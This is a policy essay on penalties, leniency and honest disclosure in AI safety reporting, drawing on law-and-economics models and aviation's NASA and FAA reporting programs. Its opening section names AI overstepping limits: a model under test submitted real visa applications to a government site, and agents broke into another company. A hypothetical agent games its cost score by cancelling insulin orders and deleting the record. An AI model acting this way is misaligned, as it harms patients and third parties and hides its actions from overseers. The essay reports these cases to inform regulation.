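# Penalties and Honest Disclosure in AI Safety Reporting

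## What do AI developers know that regulators need to hear?

AI safety reporting is the practice of telling public authorities about the harms, failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems. The authorities depend on it because the companies that build the systems have most of the information. Officials can test a released chatbot, but they may never learn what an unreleased model did on the company's own servers unless the company tells them. A company that expects a fine, a lawsuit or a ban has a reason not to report. Aviation, medicine and other industries faced this problem long before AI companies did, and they have tried both punishing people who fail to report problems and being lenient with those who do.

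### What a frontier developer can see

The most relevant companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by how much computing power they use to train a model. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year, as the law firm DWT (2025) explains.

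*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a frontier AI developer could tell a government. The list includes current and planned training runs and the results of safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also covers signs that a model can deceive people, break into computers or help design weapons, along with a record of accidents and close calls. The last and least comfortable item is any occasion when the company's own safety procedures failed or staff did not follow them.

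Outsiders are unlikely to be able to reconstruct any of this. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. California's legislators considered this to some degree. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the bill's summary at CalMatters. Kolt and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where they get privileged access to new products.

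Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts an event that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model switched to the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 unfinished visa applications, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said the episode never compromised its systems. Officials might have noticed some oddly empty applications, but they would have had trouble working out that an AI model under test had sent them, or why. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

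Developers are not the only source, though. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in the summer of 2026, the victim could also report the breach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* credits independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, alongside the AI firms, with bringing that year's incidents to public notice. Developers also don't know everything that happens on their own machines, so regulators need to hear some things that developers would learn only by looking. After the OpenAI incident, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026).

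### Incidents, near misses and dangerous findings

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. This follows the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. A dangerous finding is a test result showing that a model has a hazardous ability or behaves hazardously, whether or not any incident has occurred.

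A hypothetical case shows the difference between an incident, a near miss and a dangerous finding. Suppose a hospital chain lets an AI agent order its medicines. The agent cancels the standing order for insulin to save money, and two patients go without. That is a harmful incident. If a pharmacist restores the order before anyone misses a dose, it is a near miss. Now suppose that six months earlier, before any hospital had the agent, the developer's testers tried it in a mock pharmacy. They saw that it cancelled orders whenever this improved its cost score, then deleted the record of having done so. That is a dangerous finding, and it is probably the most useful information of the three, because someone could have acted on it before any patient was at risk.

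Wei and Heim also separate such things from incidents, using the word "issue" for a condition in a system that could lead to an incident. They note that sometimes only experts or red-teamers can discover an issue, so a reporting form designed for the public may never catch it. Legal definitions can be much narrower. US state AI laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, which in California, according to DWT's summary, must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so the pharmacist example would not count.

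### Why the harmless events matter

The main argument for collecting near misses is that they are far more common than incidents that cause serious harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. The study itself, *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI* (Mansouri, Aran and colleagues, 2016), gives somewhat different figures. It examined 1,290 incident reports from a large academic medical center that carried out about 362,000 MRI scans over six and a half years. About 75% of the reports involved no harm and 24% involved temporary or minor harm. Eight reports described permanent or major harm and two described a death, which together make up less than 1%, as Wei and Heim say.

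A much larger and newer set of reports supports the same conclusion. Pennsylvania requires hospitals and other acute care facilities to report both harm and near misses (Patient Safety Authority, *Reporting Requirements*). The state uses "incident" only for near misses and calls harmful events "serious events". In *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, Kepner and Jones (2026) counted 326,672 reports for the year, 96% of them in the no-harm category. If the state had asked only about harm, it would have received about 13,000 reports.

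These percentages are shares of the incidents that staff reported, and many incidents go unreported. *Magnetic resonance imaging incidents are severely underreported*, a survey of 13 Swedish units, found that only 38% of incidents had led to a formal report. If staff report injuries more readily than near misses, the true share of near misses is even higher. But a "no harm" report does not always describe a near miss. The most common reason for a report in the MRI study was a problem with the test order, and some of those were presumably clerical errors that could never have hurt anyone.

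The whole argument also assumes that near misses have the same underlying causes as real injuries. In *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems*, Leape and Abookire (2005) define a near miss as a serious error that fails to cause injury by chance or because someone intercepts it. They say that safety experts assume the causes are the same, "though not proven".

The assumption seems reasonable for the insulin order, where only an alert pharmacist separates the two outcomes. AI may not have anything like the hospital ratio, and Wei and Heim say only that near misses will be similarly valuable if AI incidents occur in similar proportions. But the argument does not depend on the exact ratio, because the harms that worry people most about frontier models are rare and very large. A regulator who waits to learn from a few of them will act too late.

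### What speaking costs

Kolt and colleagues name several deterrents to reporting: the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the worry that rivals will not report in turn. A fuller list of the risks to developers would include action by regulators or customers.

- A regulator may fine the company.
- People whom the system harmed may sue, with the company's own report as evidence.
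- A regulator may order the company to restrict the model, delay it or withdraw it.
- Customers may take their business elsewhere.
- Bad publicity may damage the company's name, whether or not anyone was hurt.
- Competitors may learn from the report how the model works, or simply gain by staying silent while the reporting company looks like the careless one.

Only the fine is a penalty in the narrow sense, and a regulator can promise to waive it without changing the other five. An order to restrict a model is especially awkward because its purpose is to protect the public, so no sensible authority could promise to leave a dangerous model running as a reward for honesty. Yet such an order may cost a company far more than any fine if most of its revenue comes from that model.

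Fear of lawsuits seems to be a strong deterrent to reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The physicians were describing what they would do as individuals, which is quite different from what a company's lawyers would advise, but the worry about lawsuits is the same.

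Near misses ought to be easier to admit. Leape and Abookire argue that the person who reports one runs no risk of blame or litigation, since there was no harm, and may deserve praise for catching the error. That fits the pharmacist very well, but it fits the company that built the agent less well. Nobody can sue over an injury that did not happen, but the company still faces headlines and nervous customers, and its report may show that it broke its own safety rules. A dangerous finding is harder to report in one respect, since it may be about a product the company has not yet sold and badly wants to sell.

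### Learning and accountability

Authorities collect reports for learning and for accountability. Learning means finding out what went wrong so that it does not happen again, there or anywhere else. Accountability means holding someone responsible, by ordering corrections or imposing penalties. Most people want both, and in the abstract the two do not conflict.

According to Leape and Abookire, reporting systems designed for learning are usually voluntary, cover a wide range of events and work best when reports are confidential. Systems designed for accountability are usually mandatory, cover a short list of serious events, such as an unexpected death or surgery on the wrong body part, and are backed by sanctions. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both aims are rare because the aims often require opposite design choices. Their example is a voluntary scheme in which companies report directly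 to the agency that can fine them. The scheme depends on candor, which the prospect of a fine discourages. They suggest running separate systems, each with a single goal. American aviation does something like this by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect their confidential reports.

Wei and Heim cite Leape and Abookire to support the point that a single system rarely serves both accountability and learning, but Leape and Abookire are more hopeful than the citation suggests. They think one system can balance the two, and that accountability systems "can (and should)" also be learning systems if agencies investigate the reports and spread the lessons.

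They give a second explanation for why accountability systems receive so few reports. The risk of sanctions makes hospitals reluctant to report events they can conceal. Most reports also get no response, so hospitals come to see reporting as all risk and no gain. If that is right, softer penalties would fix only part of the problem. A regulator who gave useful feedback might receive more reports even with the penalties in place.

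Accountability also has benefits, which a reporting regime would lose if it served only for learning. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Those laws cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful when they knew they would have to report breaches.

### A duty to report and a choice to share

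A developer may disclose safety information because the law requires it or because it chooses to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, drew this distinction in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The brief defines incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority, triggered by a specific event that meets set criteria and usually required by law. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, in which everyone contributes and benefits. This exchange depends on trust, and the Forum warns that its value erodes quickly if participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage.

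The Forum therefore argues that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels, and that taking part in such a channel should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then limit what they share. This is plausible, but it is also the position one would expect from an association of the companies that would have to report. Pennsylvania shows that a legal duty can cover near misses and bring in hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

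The voluntary route can also leave regulators unaware of a near miss that half a dozen companies know about. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but so far they have piloted the arrangement only among themselves, and the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments.

In the United States, AI companies still have much choice over what they disclose. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no single federal law aimed at frontier developers and no broad legal requirement to disclose. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote at the end of November that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments are demanding change. State laws and the European Union's rules already impose some duties, and more may follow.

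Any new duty will need a penalty behind it, or companies could ignore it without consequence. But often nobody outside the company saw the near misses and dangerous findings that regulators most need to hear about, so a company that fears the penalty has a fair chance of hiding them. The question is whether regulators can punish misconduct and still receive honest reports under the same regime.

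## When does a penalty make a company hide a problem?

Suppose a developer knows about a problem, such as the agent's behavior in the mock pharmacy, and nobody outside the company does. Reporting the problem is certain to hurt the company somewhat, while staying silent may hurt it more later or not at all.

### The arithmetic of staying silent

The choice depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the authorities discover the problem without a report.
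- F is the fine if they discover it.
- R is the fine if the company reports it first.
- C is the concealment penalty, an added sanction for hiding a reportable event or lying about it.
- D is the sum of the other costs that follow once people learn of the problem, such as lawsuits, lost customers and a delayed or restricted model.

A company that reports pays R + D. A company that stays silent pays F + C + D if the authorities find out and nothing if they don't, so on average silence costs p(F + C + D). A company that cares only about its average cost will report when

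R + D < p(F + C + D).

Here are four cases, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| p | F | C | D | Expected cost of silence | The company reports if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | R is below 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 6 | never, even at R = 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 500 | 50 | 56 | R is below 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 54 | R is below 4 |

In the first case, halving the fine would not persuade the company to report, because it would pay $5 million for certain if it reported and $1 million on average if it stayed silent. In the second case, even waiving the fine would fail, because reporting would still cost at least $50 million, while silence costs $6 million on average. Only a concealment penalty above $440 million, 44 times the original fine, would persuade the company to report. When discovery is very likely, as in the last case, a fairly ordinary discount on the fine is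 enough.

Suppose the regulator adds $1 million to the fine for the event itself, whether or not the company reports it. At p = 0.1, this adds $1 million to the cost of reporting but only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence, so reporting becomes less attractive. Adding $1 million to the concealment penalty instead raises the expected cost of silence by $100,000 and leaves the cost of reporting unchanged. Without a concealment penalty, a company that faces the same fine either way will never report unless discovery is certain, however large the fine.

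Lawyers who advise companies on whether to confess to the US government reason in much the same way. According to Steptoe's *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, the choice depends on what prosecutors offer, the cost of an investigation, the probability of detection and how quickly that probability is changing.

The inequality leaves some things out. A cover-up may anger customers more than the original problem would have, and that anger works like a penalty for concealment. Candor may also have benefits. Anthropic reported its model's stray visa applications even though p was presumably low, perhaps because it expected D to be small or valued a reputation for honesty.

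### Why a discount need not weaken the law

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved that charging a company less because it confessed need not be a gift to wrongdoers. In their basic model, people break a rule if the benefit to them is at least as large as the punishment they expect. The authority inspects people at random, at a fixed cost per inspection. The model has no equivalent of D and no separate penalty for concealment, so a silent offender expects to pay pF. With a fine of $10 million and a one-in-ten chance of inspection, that is $1 million.

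The authority then offers to charge exactly that amount, R = pF, to anyone who confesses. Someone thinking of breaking the rule faces an expected cost of $1 million before the offer and a certain cost of $1 million after it. The same people break the rule as before, but now they confess. The authority saves money because it no longer has to inspect anyone who has confessed.

Suppose that 200 companies out of 1,000 break a rule and that each inspection costs $100,000. Without confessions, the regulator inspects 100 companies for $10 million, catches about 20 offenders and collects $200 million in fines. If all 200 offenders confess and pay $1 million each, the regulator collects the same amount. It then inspects a tenth of the other 800 companies for $8 million, so it saves $2 million and learns of 200 violations instead of about 20. For AI safety, the extra knowledge is probably worth far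 more than the saving.

The regulator must keep inspecting, because the companies confess only out of fear that it will catch them anyway. Kaplow and Shavell also consider a case with several offenses of differing severity. The best policy there is to most often inspect people who report no offense, and never inspect those who confess to the worst one, since they already pay the highest charge. A regulator who followed this policy would most often inspect the companies that never report anything.

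The discount also has to be large when detection is unlikely. To bring the fine down to pF, the regulator must cut it by a share of 1 − p, which is 90% when p is 0.1 and 10% when p is 0.9. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below one. They give this as one reason people stay silent. Two others are that some offenders underestimate the risk and some correctly judge that they are unlikely to be caught.

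The result depends heavily on the fine being the main cost. Once D is included, the charge that makes reporting and silence equally expensive (with no concealment penalty) is pF − (1 − p)D. With p = 0.1, F = 10 and D = 50, the charge is −44, so the regulator would have to pay the company $44 million to report. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain that paying companies to report is a bad idea because a company could encourage misconduct, profit from it, and then collect the reward.

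### When the discount is too generous

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator who self-reports pays the full expected fine. Regulators in practice may charge much less, which weakens deterrence. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that profits from misconduct over many periods. In each period, the company can either confess and stop or carry on. If it carries on, the authorities have a 40% chance of catching it. The company also chooses how much harm to do, and it does more when it expects to pay less.

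In one of Admati and colleagues' examples, the full fine equals two thirds of the profits from misconduct. A 50% discount for confessing increases total expected harm by about 17%, and a 90% discount increases it by about 47%. The discount shortens the misconduct, but the company commits so much more of it beforehand that the public is worse off. When the fine equals only a sixth of the profits, the same discounts reduce harm by about 0.5% and 1.5%. They conclude that discounts help only where fines are much too low, and that raising the fines would work better in those cases. They also prove that a discount never reduces the harm, and may increase it, if the opportunity for misconduct comes only once.

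This is a serious objection to generous leniency for deliberate wrongdoing. It has less force against leniency for accidents and surprising test results, because a company doesn't choose how many of those to have the way it chooses how much to pollute, though it does choose how careful to be. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, finds that promising gentler future enforcement to companies that report their own violations increases auditing, repair and disclosure of inadvertent violations. But Stafford adds that, under reasonable conditions, such self-policing can replace deliberate compliance, which may harm the environment.

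The two results don't contradict each other, because Admati and colleagues leave enforcement costs out of their model, and Kaplow and Shavell mainly aim to reduce those costs. A company confesses voluntarily because confessing is cheaper than staying silent, so a discount for confessing can at best leave deterrence unchanged. A penalty for concealment also encourages reporting, but it makes wrongdoing more expensive.

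### Earlier repairs

A report can also lead to a repair. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, studies violations that a firm can clean up, such as a chemical spill. Firms that report a violation always clean it up, whereas firms that don't report it clean it up only if an authority catches them. If ten companies each have a leak they don't report, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, about one of them will fix it.

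An AI developer might well behave better than this. It could repair a dangerous model to protect its customers without telling anyone. The public would benefit from the repair, but rival developers whose models have the same fault would learn nothing from it.

The cost of cleaning up complicates Innes's point. It is part of D, because a firm that stays silent and escapes discovery never pays it. An expensive repair therefore discourages reporting, much as an order to restrict a model does.

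### How liability can discourage a company from policing itself

So far we have assumed that the company knows about its problem from the start. But a company often learns of a problem only by looking for it, and the law can make it expensive to look. Arlen (1994) identified this difficulty in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman later illustrated it with a simple example involving strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongs however hard it tried to prevent them.

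A hypothetical brokerage is deciding whether to record its brokers' phone calls. Without recordings, five brokers commit fraud, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each fraud. With recordings, only three brokers commit fraud, but the chance of detection rises to one in two because investigators can demand the recordings. If the fine is $10 million per detected fraud, the firm expects to pay $10 million without recordings and $15 million with them, plus the cost of the equipment. Recording prevents two frauds but raises the firm's expected fines by $5 million, and doubling the fine would double that increase to $10 million.

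The outcome depends on the numbers. If recording left only one fraudulent broker, expected fines would fall to $5 million and the firm might buy the equipment. Arlen and Kraakman argue that monitoring both deters wrongs and exposes those that remain. If exposure costs the firm more than deterrence saves it, no fine is large enough to make the firm monitor. The same reasoning could apply to a developer deciding whether to test a model for dangerous abilities.

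One remedy is to make the fine depend on what the company did about misconduct. If a company that monitors, investigates and reports properly owes nothing, its own records can no longer expose it to a fine. But with complete immunity, the company would no longer pay for the harm its business causes, so it would do too much of the activity that causes the harm.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer high penalties that fall substantially for companies that police themselves. The reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a $4 million harm that the authorities detect half the time would carry a penalty of $8 million. Courts would have to judge what counts as proper monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman expect this to be hardest in industries with no standard way of monitoring. Frontier AI looks like one of those industries.

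### Managers who are not the firm

All of this treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a manager usually decides whether to report, and that manager's costs differ from the company's. In the case where p is 0.9 and D is 50, suppose the fine for reporting is $1 million. Reporting costs the company $51 million and silence costs it $54 million on average, so it should report. But suppose the head of the product will lose a $2 million bonus if the company reports. If the authorities discover the problem later, she loses the same amount only if she still works there, and she puts the chance of that at one half. She keeps quiet because silence costs her $900,000 on average, less than the $2 million she would lose by reporting.

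Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but don't directly bear the company's liability for it, and that some will have retired or changed jobs before anyone detects the misconduct. They think this makes corporate liability less effective but doesn't change how it should be designed, and that the law may need separate incentives for individuals.

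In theory, fining the manager works well. In an example from Admati and colleagues, the authorities fine a manager twice her usual pay for misconduct that benefits shareholders. To make the misconduct worthwhile for her again, shareholders would have to raise her stake in the company from 0.4% to almost 9.3%, which would cost them about 11 times the fine.

They can instead promise to pay the fine for her, which is much cheaper. Such promises are routine. Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, has agreed to cover its directors and executive officers as far as Delaware law permits. Delaware excludes knowing violations of law, but only after a final judgment, which few cases reach.

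Companies can't serve a prison sentence for their managers, so criminal liability is harder for companies to shield them from. But it needs to be designed as carefully as a corporate fine, because the threat of prison over the original problem gives a manager a strong reason to hide it, while the threat of prison for hiding it gives a reason to disclose it. Arlen and Kraakman cite a 1989 California law that makes managers personally liable if they fail to report certain violations.

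### Promises a regulator may not keep

When a company decides whether to report, it doesn't yet know R, only what the regulator has promised. After the company confesses, the regulator no longer needs to be generous, and an angry public may want a punishment.

The company in the earlier example will report if R is below $4 million. If the regulator promises to charge nothing, but the company sees a 50% chance that the regulator will impose the full $10 million anyway, the company expects to pay $5 million and stays silent. It would report only if it thought the chance of a broken promise was below 40%.

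The US Department of Justice has tried for years to make its promises to companies more believable. A company that confesses to a crime can earn a declination, a decision not to prosecute. According to Hogan Lovells' *Closing the gap*, the department's Criminal Division used to offer a "presumption" of declination, but in May 2025 it began stating that it would decline. In March 2026 the department extended that approach to nearly all corporate criminal cases, apart from antitrust. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* quotes Matthew Galeotti, who had led the Criminal Division, as saying that certainty was "just as important as the policy itself".

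According to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ increases certainty for companies disclosing wrongdoing* (2026), the promise still applies only if the company discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and puts things right in good time, and if there are no aggravating circumstances. Where there are, such as severe harm or pervasive misconduct, prosecutors decide case by case. Companies with the most serious problems to report therefore have the least assurance about how they will be treated.

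How soon a company learns whether it will be prosecuted also matters. Johnson, Stanford and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy, Superseding Component-Specific Programs* that the new policy replaced a program at the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan. Under that program, they write, companies received a conditional declination within weeks of a report. Under the department-wide policy, a company gets its answer only when the investigation ends.

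Companies that were considering whether to confess under the Manhattan terms had to reconsider, which shows how easily an agency can replace its own policy. A statutory safe harbor would be harder to withdraw. But even a perfectly reliable promise would lower only R and leave most of D in place.

### Fines that are too small or too large

Some fines are too small to affect the decision. If F is $1 million and p is 0.1, the expected fine is $100,000, and the legal fees for drafting the report may be higher than that. In the example from Admati and colleagues where the fine takes a sixth of the profits, a company offered a 50% reduction in the fine plans to confess in the eighth period. By then there is a 97.2% chance that the authorities have already caught it, so the offer hardly ever produces a confession.

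A huge fine doesn't encourage disclosure if the discounted fine for reporting grows in proportion. If reporting halves the fine F and a hidden problem has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the company expects to pay 0.5F if it reports and 0.1F if it stays silent. Silence is cheaper whether F is $10 million or $10 billion.

A huge penalty for concealment could work in principle, but only if the company believes the authorities would impose it. Admati and colleagues note that authorities may avoid large fines for fear of hurting innocent people, and that politicians may protect companies they consider important. A court seems unlikely to approve a $440 million penalty for hiding a near miss that injured nobody. If the company thought it had only a one-in-four chance of paying the penalty after discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $1.76 billion.

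Better detection is the more practical approach. If reporting carries no fine, F is $10 million and D is $50 million, raising the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the necessary concealment penalty from $440 million to $40 million.

### Harms greater than the company could pay for

A company can't lose more than it has. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible fine, which they suggest reading as the offender's wealth, is at least as large as the harm. That assumption fails for the worst harms people fear from AI, which would exceed the company's wealth.

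Suppose a developer worth $100 billion finds a fault with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a repair costing $3 billion is well worth it for society. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't pay for the repair, and it won't want to tell a regulator who would insist on one.

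A company has even more reason to hide a problem if disclosure alone would ruin it. Being caught would then be no worse than reporting, so the company would stay silent as long as it had any chance of avoiding discovery. A larger fine can't change this, because the company would already lose everything.

The threat of prison can still frighten executives. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, threatening to imprison people who stay silent makes self-reporting work better, and because everyone reports, nobody goes to prison. Real executives are less predictable, and some would stay silent and risk prison.

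A developer with a near miss or a dangerous finding is usually still solvent, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. A penalty for concealment can therefore hurt it, and a repair may cost far less than a disaster would. That gives regulators a reason to penalize a company for hiding early warnings, when it still has something to lose.

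## How did aviation persuade people to report their own mistakes?

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers in the United States send NASA more than 10,000 safety reports in a typical month. No law requires these reports, and many describe the writer's own mistakes. The reporting system grew out of a crash that lessons from an earlier near miss might have prevented.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

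On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The plane hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators found another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

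The other airline was United, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. United had told its own pilots about the near miss, but there was no system for passing the details to pilots at other airlines, and TWA's crew never got the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in the spring of 1975. The FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licenses. It recognized that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to a statement in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. NASA runs the system, and the FAA pays for it and offers pilots an incentive to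 use it.

### What happens to a report

One of the reports in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) came from a private pilot flying alone up the California coast. The pilot wanted to cross the controlled airspace around Monterey and radioed at least four times without an answer. The pilot then descended to pass underneath it, turned east to stay within gliding distance of land, and flew about half a mile into the core of the airspace, which extends down to the surface. The intrusion lasted about a minute. The pilot blamed a loss of awareness and the decision to fly under the airspace instead of over it. The pilot also wrote that radio reception along that coast had been poor for years and suggested putting a transceiver on a ridge.

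A pilot can file such a report online or by post. To earn protection, the pilot must file within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

Two NASA analysts screen each report within five working days. Most of the analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA leaves the reporter's name on it and passes it on. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents.

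NASA removes the reporter's identity from all other reports. The top of the form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst may call the reporter with questions, but NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete any other details that could identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. If the FAA later asked who had flown into Monterey's airspace, NASA would have no name to give, but the pilot would still have the stamped strip as proof of filing on time.

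NASA assigns every report to a broad category, but its analysts pick only some for detailed coding and entry in a public database. When several people report the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. If a report reveals a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA alerts an organization that can correct it, but can't order the correction. NASA also publishes instructive reports in a monthly newsletter, where the Monterey pilot's account appeared in August 2026.

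In its early days, the system received about 400 reports a month. In June 2026 it received 11,992, almost half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA issued 35 alerts. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

### What the FAA waives

The FAA gives people who report to NASA two protections. One is a promise not to seek the reports, and not to use them or anything derived from them in an enforcement action, unless they concern a crime or an accident. A federal regulation backs that promise. The FAA also says that nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

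The other protection matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example because a controller saw the plane on radar. The agency can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
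- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

The FAA waives the sanction but still records the finding of a violation. Pilots may send NASA as many reports as they like, but a pilot with a finding on record can't use the waiver for the next five years.

"Inadvertent" is also narrower than "not deliberate". *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, by the law firm Shackelford, describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, upheld a judge's finding that a pilot had acted neither deliberately nor inadvertently. A federal appeals court explained the difference in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), the case of an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport. Someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has spilled it inadvertently,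 but someone who sets the cup on the very edge of a table hasn't, even if they didn't mean it to fall, because they chose to put it there.

For an eligible pilot, reporting is worthwhile even when the FAA is quite unlikely to discover the violation. Filing doesn't raise p, the chance of discovery, because NASA doesn't pass on the pilot's name. For the same reason, D, the harm from other people finding out, is close to zero. A pilot who stays silent loses pF on average, while reporting takes perhaps half an hour of paperwork.

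The FAA's offer is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, which still penalizes people who confess. In theory, this generosity should make pilots slightly more careless. The exclusions limit that effect, and pilots have another strong reason to fly carefully because their own lives are at risk.

### Reports to the airline

Because NASA de-identifies reports, nobody can ask the reporter more questions or send that particular pilot for retraining once the strip has been returned. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees instead report to their own airline, under an agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a labor union.

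A joint event review committee, with a member from each of those parties, reads the reports. It tries to reach a consensus on whether to accept each report, what caused the event and what should happen next, although the FAA keeps its legal powers. If the committee accepts a report and the employee completes any corrective work, such as retraining, the FAA does not seek a fine or a suspension. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification or an intentional disregard for safety.

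The committee, unlike ASRS, lets the FAA see how a particular airline handles a particular problem. It also requires workers to trust their employer and a government inspector with their names. Having a union representative on the committee presumably makes that easier.

An employee's report may reveal that the airline itself broke a rule, which could make managers want staff to report less. The FAA addresses this with an exception in its program for companies. Normally a company must disclose a violation before the FAA learns of it, but the agency can still accept the disclosure if it learned of the violation from an ASAP report.

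### A bargain for companies

That program is the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which covers airlines, repair shops, flight schools and other certified businesses. It is the closest aviation equivalent to leniency for an AI developer, because it protects the company instead of the individual. The current terms are in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). The agency accepts a self-disclosure if it meets five conditions:

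- The company told the FAA immediately, within 24 hours of detecting the apparent violation and before the agency learned of it by other means.
- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- It does not cast reasonable doubt on whether the company is qualified to operate.
- The company acted at once to stop the conduct that led to the violation.
- The company has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" that satisfies the FAA.

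Suppose an airline discovers that it missed a required inspection on four planes. It must stop flying them and tell its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees it, within 24 hours. A senior airline manager must make the disclosure or sign a letter confirming that management knows about it. The inspector then decides whether to accept the disclosure, and the inspector's manager reviews that decision within 10 business days.

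After the FAA accepts the disclosure, the airline has 10 business days to send a written report, or 30 calendar days if it needs longer to design the fix. In the report, the airline identifies the root causes, explains why the violation was neither reckless nor intentional, and lists each corrective step with a date and a responsible person. The inspector can send the report back for changes as often as necessary. The airline then carries out the corrective steps and audits itself to check that they worked. If the inspector and the inspector's manager are satisfied, the FAA closes the case with an email.

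The airline therefore pays for a repair instead of a fine. Under the 2006 version of the program, the FAA also sent the company a letter of correction, a mild reprimand that took the place of a civil penalty. AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023) reports that in October 2015 the agency stopped copying disclosures from its online system into its enforcement database. The online system no longer includes the option of a letter of correction. The FAA now takes no action over a disclosure it accepts, provided the company completes the fix.

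Federal rules also protect the disclosure from public release if the company labels it properly. This reduces D, although the airline still bears the cost of grounding and repairing its planes.

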